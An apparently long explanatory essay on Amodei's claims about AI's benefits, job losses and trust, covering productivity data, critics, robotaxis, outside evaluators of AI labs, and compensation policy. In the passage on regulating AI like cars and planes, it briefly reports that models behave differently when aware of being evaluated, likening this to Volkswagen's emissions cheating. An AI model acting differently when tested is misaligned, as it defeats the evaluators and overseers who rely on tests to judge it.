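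Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that, after adjusting for hidden investments connected with computers and software, American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than official figures showed. This measure compares output with both labor and capital. Kristina McElheran and colleagues found a similar pattern for AI in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025). Factories that adopted AI tended to become less productive at first, and earlier adopters did better later. But the data came from before ChatGPT and covered manufacturing, where AI often controls machines.

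The J-curve is a limited defense of AI because a useless technology would also cause an initial dip in productivity. The two cases differ only later. If AI is useful, firms that have finished reorganizing should then become more productive than similar firms that never started. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted, on average, that AI would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. The average prediction in the United States was 2.25 percent. Gains of that size would help slow-growing economies, but they are far smaller than the growth described in Amodei's essay.

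### What could an ordinary person have noticed?

Amodei's explanation for why trust is scarce depends on benefits people can feel, and most of AI's achievements so far are hard for the public to see.

| Promised benefit | Position in late 2026 | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Cures for major diseases | Some promising drugs in trials or under review | Patients in those trials |
| Faster science | Famous mathematical problems solved | Researchers, and people who follow science news |
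| Much faster growth | Productivity growing at about its recent average | Almost nobody |
| Help with everyday tasks | In wide use | Anyone who uses a chatbot |

The chatbots themselves are the main exception. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to value them in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). They asked Americans how much money they would want for giving up generative AI for a month, and the average among users was $98. Multiplied by about 82 million users and 12 months, that comes to roughly $97 billion a year. National output includes very little of this, because most people use the free versions.

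The total is rough because people may find it hard to say how much they would accept to give up a tool. Still, tens of millions of Americans value what AI companies have delivered, so it isn't vaporware. But it is much less than the companies promised, and someone who has heard that AI will cure cancer could reasonably be disappointed if it has so far only helped them with emails.

Even when the larger benefits arrive, people may not connect them with AI. A patient whose psoriasis clears up next year will probably thank the dermatologist and may never learn that AI helped find the drug.

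### Who calls the warnings marketing?

Critics accuse Amodei of advertising Anthropic's models by making them sound frighteningly powerful. They also accuse him of wanting to scare governments into passing rules that would hurt his competitors, a form of regulatory capture. Many of these attacks are unrelated to jobs.

Two weeks after Amodei made his job forecast, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, criticized it and said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). By July 2026, he was instead criticizing the idea that AI will end humanity, which he called "complete nonsense", and complaining that "science fiction" was influencing policy (Axios, 2026, *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*). He worried that an overreaction could slow adoption, so he and Amodei both think public attitudes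 affect how fast AI spreads.

David Sacks objected to warnings about AI in general. *The dark horse of AI labs*, a mid-2025 Schumpeter column in the Economist, reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts accused Anthropic of belonging to a "doomer industrial complex". That October, after Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of AI, Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for the spread of state AI laws.

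In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped a large cyberattack in which AI did most of the work. When a US senator expressed alarm, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). He said Anthropic was using dubious studies to get open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, "regulated out of existence".

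Thornhill's question at the FT lunch, which Amodei laughed at, was also about security, specifically the alarm over Mythos. Thornhill later said on the podcast *Are Anthropic really the good guys?* (2026) that stirring up fear would be a "rather peculiar" way to advertise. His colleague Christina Criddle took the cynics more seriously, pointing out that other models, including an earlier, publicly available one from Anthropic, could already do much of what Mythos did.

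### What has Amodei answered?

In July 2025, Amodei told the Big Technology Podcast (2025) that he gets very angry when people call him a doomer. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes him as calling it "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" that he wants to control the whole industry because he thinks only he can build AI safely.

He also said his father died in 2006 of an illness that doctors could then cure about half the time. Within three or four years, the cure rate had risen to about 95 percent. Amodei said this was why he feels AI's benefits are urgent. His experience is a good reason to believe he means his promises, and perhaps also that he would not exaggerate dangers just to slow AI down.

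On CBS's *60 Minutes* that November, Amodei denied that Anthropic's safety work was "safety theater". But he has been open about the conflict of interest. Rogelberg quotes him as saying in February 2026 that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure".

In June 2026 he told Bloomberg that the message of his job forecast was "definitely not 'doom is coming'". He said he had always meant that he didn't know what would happen, but that the forecast gave "an order of magnitude for how crazy things could be". In a shorter film from the same series, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, he rejected the phrase "doom marketing" and called his warnings an appeal for society to respond.

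An estimate of 50 percent that could be wrong by "an order of magnitude" would be consistent with AI eliminating only 5 percent of entry-level office jobs. Few people who heard the forecast would have understood it that way.

### Does the charge hold up?

Amodei's commercial interest is a reason to check his warnings, but it doesn't show that they are false. His critics have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells more chips if AI spreads quickly, and Huang lobbied to sell them to China, which Amodei opposes. Meta had released many open models when LeCun accused Anthropic of trying to destroy such models.

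A sincere warning can also work as an advertisement. An executive who hears that AI could do the work of half of all junior analysts has a reason to buy it. Security warnings can have the same effect. Amodei told Bloomberg's film crew that some of the first companies to try Mythos called it "a super weapon" and begged Anthropic not to release it. He may have been reporting their reaction accurately, but it is also a strong endorsement of the product.

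There is good evidence that Amodei's concern about safety is sincere. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, almost five years before Anthropic existed. He told Bloomberg that holding back Mythos hurt Anthropic commercially and that cutting off customers in China cost the company several hundred million dollars. The China decision is the stronger evidence, because restricting Mythos also brought Anthropic enormous publicity and the attention of governments and central banks.

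The accusation of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. Safety rules usually burden small companies more than rich ones, and they can be especially hard on open-source developers, who can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI regulation, which it might have done out of either sincere concern or self-interest. But its support for SB 53 suggests that it isn't trying to crush start-ups, because that California safety law places its main duties on AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

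Of the warnings, the job forecast is the hardest to explain as an attempt at regulatory capture. Warnings about hacking might lead to rules on open models, but warnings about unemployment are more likely to lead to taxes on AI or limits on replacing workers. Anthropic would be one of the first companies to pay such taxes, and Amodei himself has suggested taxing the use of AI models. Advertising is a more plausible motive, since employers learn from the forecast how much work the product might do.

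### Have the warnings come true?

The security warnings have held up well. Amodei said in June that Mythos had found 271 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Criddle, despite her doubts about the hype, said that people were using AI for cyberattacks before Mythos appeared. The warning LeCun attacked described a real danger, even if he is right that Anthropic hoped to gain from it.

Amodei's record on work is more mixed. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and perhaps nearly all of it within a year. By that September, most programmers were still using AI for far less than 90 percent of their code. In June 2026, he told Bloomberg that AI wrote all or almost all of the code at Anthropic. He was roughly right about what the models would be able to do but too optimistic about how soon everyone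 else would use them that way.

He may be making the same mistake about jobs. Nearly everyone at his company is enthusiastic about AI, and conditions there are a poor guide to those in an insurance office. Executives decide how many people such offices employ, and those in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to reduce their workforce by 0.7 percent over three years. American employees who answered the same question expected an increase of 0.5 percent. These figures cover all staff, so cuts among beginners could be larger, but neither group seems to expect an upheaval.

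Some of Amodei's warnings are almost impossible to check. He told Bloomberg there was a 10 to 25 percent chance that civilization would collapse. If civilization survives, that won't prove him wrong, because he thought survival was more likely.

Amodei's promises and warnings mostly rest on the same belief, that AI will soon be able to do nearly anything a skilled person can do at a computer. Doubting this is a reason to doubt both the promised cures and the predicted job losses. But the two need not come true at the same time. A bank can stop hiring graduates within weeks of deciding that AI can do their work, whereas a cancer drug designed by the same AI would need years of trials. Even if Amodei is right about both, the public could see job losses for most of a decade before the cures arrive.

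## What would earn trust, and could AI's gains pay for the disruption?

Amodei talks about trust as something AI needs more of, but the British philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks more trust is the wrong aim. In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she points out that Bernard Madoff's clients lost their savings to his fraud because they trusted him too much. She argues that people should trust those who deserve it and no one else.

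For O'Neill, someone deserves trust in a particular task if they are competent, honest and reliable when doing it. She might trust a schoolteacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. A company can't make people trust it, but it can behave well, give them evidence they can use to judge it, and give them some power over it. O'Neill trusts the shop where she buys socks because it takes them back without asking questions.

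If AI companies gained trust they didn't deserve, more firms would stop checking drafts that are wrong 10 percent of the time, as in the earlier example. Amodei and others have suggested that the industry could earn trust by delivering visible benefits, being honest about harm, submitting to outside tests and sharing its gains. Each of these might raise trust, but O'Neill would ask whether it gives people a good reason to trust.

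### What robotaxis show about experience

Robotaxis are the best test of whether people come to trust AI by using it, because anyone can notice the benefit of a ride. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had opened its driverless service in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The research firm YipitData estimates that robotaxis took 15 percent of spending on rides in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16 percent in Phoenix, according to a Russian news item (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*).

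While this business was growing, most American drivers were still afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. The motoring organization AAA found in early 2025 that 61 percent were afraid and 13 percent would trust one, compared with 66 and 9 percent a year earlier. But 13 percent of American adults is about 35 million people, far more than Waymo's fleet could carry, so a service can grow quickly on the trust of a small minority, at least at first.

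Opinion seems to have improved more where people could see the cars every day. In polls by GrowSF, a local political group, support for robotaxis among San Francisco voters rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 67 percent in 2025. Experience with the cars is a plausible reason. But San Francisco has many technology workers, and voters in 2023 were also judging Cruise, a rival that has since closed its robotaxi service.

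The safety record suggests this trust is well placed. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injuries and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo employees wrote the study, but federal rules require the company to report its crashes, so outsiders can check much of the data.

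Passengers could not have learned this from their own rides. American drivers kill roughly one person per 80 million miles, and someone who rides ten miles a day would need about 22,000 years to travel that far. Passengers can tell whether a car brakes smoothly, but they need crash statistics to know whether it is safer than a human driver.

Office workers have a similar problem with AI's rare but serious errors. Most employers don't have to report such errors, so nobody can count them the way regulators count robotaxi crashes.

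Robotaxis also show the limits of this kind of trust. A passenger who comes to trust Waymo no longer needs a driver, and the driver gains nothing from the passenger's good experience. Empty cars now account for nearly half of Waymo's miles in California, and they add to traffic even for people who never ride.

### Candor about harm

In his June policy essay, Amodei rejected the view that AI needs "better marketing". He wrote that people worry because the risks are real, and he called their concern "democratic accountability working as it should". This is closer to O'Neill's position than Amodei's remark at the lunch was. If the public is right to worry, AI companies should reduce the risks before they try to reassure people.

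Cruise's collapse suggests that hiding harm can damage a company more than the harm itself. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise failed to tell regulators clearly about the dragging. California suspended its driverless permits that month, partly for withholding information, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. High costs and competition also influenced General Motors' decision.

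Some evidence suggests that admitting harm helps. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical mistakes and offering compensation when the hospitals were at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits and other contacts. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, and the hospitals were paying people as well as being honest with them, so honesty may not explain the whole drop.

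The hospitals admitted past mistakes and tried to put them right, whereas Amodei warns that his company's products may harm employment and keeps improving those products. A junior accountant could believe his warning and trust Anthropic less as a result. In the terms of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, a warning is evidence of integrity but provides little evidence of benevolence.

The warning may still help that accountant, who can learn other skills or look for a different job. For O'Neill, this would be a better reason for candor than the effect on Anthropic's reputation.

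### The comparison with cars and planes

Amodei told the FT that governments should regulate AI the way they regulate cars and airplanes, which are enormously valuable but can kill people if companies build them badly. Lapshin and Kotova report that he wanted mandatory tests, with standards as basic as requiring a car to have brakes, airbags and seat belts. He suggested that a third party could set the standards, such as the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit backed by AI companies.

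By June he wanted a stronger system, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to approve an aircraft design before airlines can use it. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tester could be a public agency or a private organization that the government licenses and inspects. It would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and AI research by AI that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model's release.

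Cars and planes are regulated more differently than the comparison implies. American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal standards, and the regulator checks afterward. The FAA approves aircraft in advance, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work, so trusting an approval means trusting those employees too. The FAA relied heavily on Boeing's staff when it approved the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019.

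AI is also harder to test than a car's brakes, which work the same way on a test track as on a road. Apollo Research, a lab that studies deceptive AI, found in earlier work with OpenAI that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. Volkswagen's diesel cars caused a similar problem, because their software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

The four dangers do not include unemployment, so a model could pass every test and then replace half of a firm's trainees. Such tests might reassure people who fear a catastrophe, but they would not reassure workers worried about losing their jobs.

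### What the outside evaluators can see and publish

Governments have not set up a system like this, so AI companies have started to bring in evaluators on their own. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. METR can look at that material and publish its conclusions.

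Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove information in certain sensitive categories and decides which information belongs in them.

METR published its first results under this arrangement on November 5. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That finding is awkward for Anthropic, and its publication is good evidence that METR can disagree with the company in public.

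METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR had the right to tell readers about the removal, and did, but they still have to take its word for what the missing evidence showed. This lets people rely on METR instead of Anthropic, which helps only if METR is trustworthy.

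Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

The last objection is the strongest. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government and can order a bank to change its practices. METR can only publish its findings, and it can do so only while Anthropic lets it stay.

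Payment is a further problem. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator and said no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it says pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code. By December 15, Anthropic plans to propose how governments could support evaluators.

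OpenAI's evaluators have less freedom. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that their access was very narrow (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

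The visits are also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. When OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

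In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms and welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but he concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such programs might achieve little if companies ignored the findings when making decisions.

*What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture at Gresham College, argues that audits should support trust only by revealing whether someone deserves it. By that standard, METR's disagreement with Anthropic is a promising start. OpenAI's evaluators have not yet shown whether they can publish findings the company would rather hide.

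### A guarantee would help a manager more

A manager deciding whether to use AI for contracts needs to know how often it makes mistakes on them, but these evaluators are studying other things. An independent laboratory could measure error rates for common office tasks. A vendor could also promise to pay for its model's mistakes, much as the shop in O'Neill's example takes back socks.

In the earlier example, an AI draft costs $1 and an unnoticed error costs the firm $500. Suppose the vendor agrees to cover that $500. If 2 percent of drafts contain an error, the vendor must charge at least $11 a draft to break even. The firm would pay that, because using AI with a checker costs $26.80. If the error rate is 10 percent, the vendor must charge at least $51, and the firm would do better to keep its checker at $30 or its employee at $40. Only a vendor with a reliable model could afford the guarantee,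 so offering it would be good evidence of reliability.

Trusting an AI tool enough to stop checking its work would also put the checker out of work. Earning that trust could therefore speed up job losses and deepen distrust of the industry, unless the people who lose work share in the gains.

### How large would the gains have to be?

If the "tool to address the disruption" that Amodei mentioned at the lunch is money, AI would have to raise output enough for the taxes on it to support displaced workers. Supporting five million of them at $50,000 a year each would cost $250 billion a year. If the government collects a quarter of the extra output in tax, AI must add $1 trillion a year to the economy, or about 3 percent of American GDP, which is now roughly $32 trillion.

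The next table applies the same assumptions to two forecasts from earlier sections and to an invented 10 percent gain. It treats a rise in productivity as an equal rise in output.

| Gain from AI | Extra output per year | Tax at 25% | Workers supported at $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66% (Acemoglu's estimate for ten years) | $211 billion | $53 billion | 1.1 million |
| 2.25% (American executives' forecast for three years) | $720 billion | $180 billion | 3.6 million |
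| 3.1% | $1 trillion | $250 billion | 5 million |
| 10% (invented) | $3.2 trillion | $800 billion | 16 million |

A 3 percent gain is small compared with the growth Amodei expects, so the tool would be more than large enough under his forecast. Under Acemoglu's estimate, it would support only about a fifth of the five million, though if AI is that weak, it will probably displace fewer people.

The danger is that AI displaces many workers without adding much output. Suppose it takes over the work of five million people who earn $70,000 each, at a cost of $10,000 per job. Total output stays the same, so a tax on *extra* output raises nothing. Employers and their customers still save $60,000 per job, or $300 billion in total. The government could support the workers by taxing those savings, but it would need $250 billion, or 83 percent of them. Few governments would try a tax that high, and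 it would remove most of the reason to use AI.

American governments already collect about a quarter of national output. But they tax wages more heavily than profits, so revenue could fall if AI moves income from workers to shareholders. The calculation also assumes that all the new revenue goes to displaced workers rather than to pensions, defense or debt.

Money alone may not be enough. Amodei wrote in June that people also need meaning and purpose, and that these are ultimately more important than income. He doesn't think policy can provide them directly.

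### Winners who could pay and winners who do

In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed counting a change as an improvement if the winners gain enough to repay the losers and still come out ahead. If AI makes shareholders and customers $100 richer and costs a clerk $60, it passes this test even if the clerk gets nothing. If the winners do pay the clerk $60, some people are better off and nobody is worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement.

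Kaldor thought economists had no special authority to say whether the winners should compensate the losers, because that was a political question. Amodei's remark about the tool leaves the same question open.

Trade with China is a discouraging precedent. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied American regions that lost factory work to Chinese imports. For each extra $1,000 of imports per worker, government payments rose by about $58 per person, a small fraction of the income people lost. Of the $58, more than $8 came from disability benefits and 23 cents from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the program Congress had created for workers hurt by imports.

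### The record of retraining

Congress set up Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to offer retraining and longer unemployment payments. A group of workers first had to convince the Labor Department that foreign trade had cost them their jobs. In an official evaluation, D'Amico and Schochet (2012) compared participants with similar unemployed workers. Four years after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,300 a year less, partly because many had spent a long time training while the others were working.

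Benjamin Hyman reached a more favorable result in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). Some officials who judged applications were more lenient than others, so he could compare workers who got help largely by luck with similar workers who didn't. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years, though their yearly advantage had faded by the end. The program stopped taking new groups of workers in July 2022 after Congress failed to renew it.

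A similar program for AI would be even harder to run. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have pay records for millions of workers and still don't claim that AI caused the decline in young people's employment. An unemployed graduate could hardly prove that a particular firm would have hired them without AI.

### Amodei's and OpenAI's proposals

In his June essay, Amodei proposes different policies depending on how bad the job losses turn out to be. For a difficult transition, he wants wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, training grants and better ways of matching people to vacancies. If AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, he expects many people to need long-term income support, such as a universal basic income or an investment account for everyone. He suggests paying for this with taxes on AI companies or a higher capital gains tax.

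In April, OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* had proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth, higher taxes on capital with less reliance on taxing wages, and trials of a 32-hour week with no loss of pay.

| Proposal | Source | Would it help a graduate whom nobody hires? |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Amodei | No, because there is no earlier wage to insure |
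| Tax incentives to avoid layoffs | Amodei | No, and firms might hire even fewer beginners |
| Training grants | Amodei | Yes, if there are jobs to train for |
| Basic income or investment accounts | Amodei | Yes |
| Public wealth fund | OpenAI | Yes, but perhaps not by much |
| 32-hour week at the same pay | OpenAI | Only if firms hire people to fill the missing hours |

Wage insurance has the best evidence behind it. It pays people part or all of the difference when they take a lower-paid job. Someone who goes from $60,000 to $45,000 would receive $15,000 a year under the full version that Amodei describes. Trade Adjustment Assistance included a smaller version for workers over 50, which paid half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people just above and below the age limit and found that eligible workers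 returned to work sooner and earned more in total. But wage insurance only helps people who can find another job, and Amodei fears that AI will take those jobs away.

Incentives to avoid layoffs waste a lot of money because the government can't tell which jobs are in danger. A $1,000 tax credit for each of the about 160 million jobs in the United States would cost $160 billion a year. Even if the credit saved all five million threatened jobs, it would cost $32,000 per job saved. Many employers would probably find $1,000 too little to change their plans.

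A wealth fund or basic income avoids the problem of proving who lost work to AI, since everyone gets the same amount. But the $250 billion that would give five million people $50,000 each would give every American adult just over $900. That might persuade many people that they have a share in AI's success, and it would reach graduates who never got a job, but it wouldn't cover anyone's rent for long.

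### Should AI companies design the remedy?

An obvious objection is that the companies whose products may displace workers are also proposing how society should respond. Anthropic published a policy framework for job displacement alongside Amodei's June essay and plans to spend heavily promoting it.

AI companies know things governments need to know, including what their next models can do and which tasks customers are handing over to AI. That is a good reason to listen to them, but not to let them choose the remedy. A company would prefer training grants, which taxpayers fund, to a tax on its own revenue, and would prefer either to a limit on replacing workers. Amodei's list does include taxes on AI companies, but the companies pay nothing unless a legislature passes one.

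Direct payments are more convincing. Amodei thinks anger about data centers is largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties, but he also says AI companies should cover the electricity price increases the centers cause, and Anthropic has pledged to do so. Residents could at least check that pledge against their bills. He and Anthropic's other founders have also promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but they will choose who receives it, and laid-off workers have no claim to it.

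American coal mining shows how an industry can pay for harm without controlling the compensation. Miners disabled by black lung disease can receive federal benefits when no mining company can be made to pay. The benefits come from a fund supported by a tax on coal. Congress sets the tax rate, and the Labor Department decides the claims. But Congress set the tax too low, and the fund has borrowed billions of dollars from the Treasury. An AI tax could also be set too low, particularly if the companies that pay it help set the rate.
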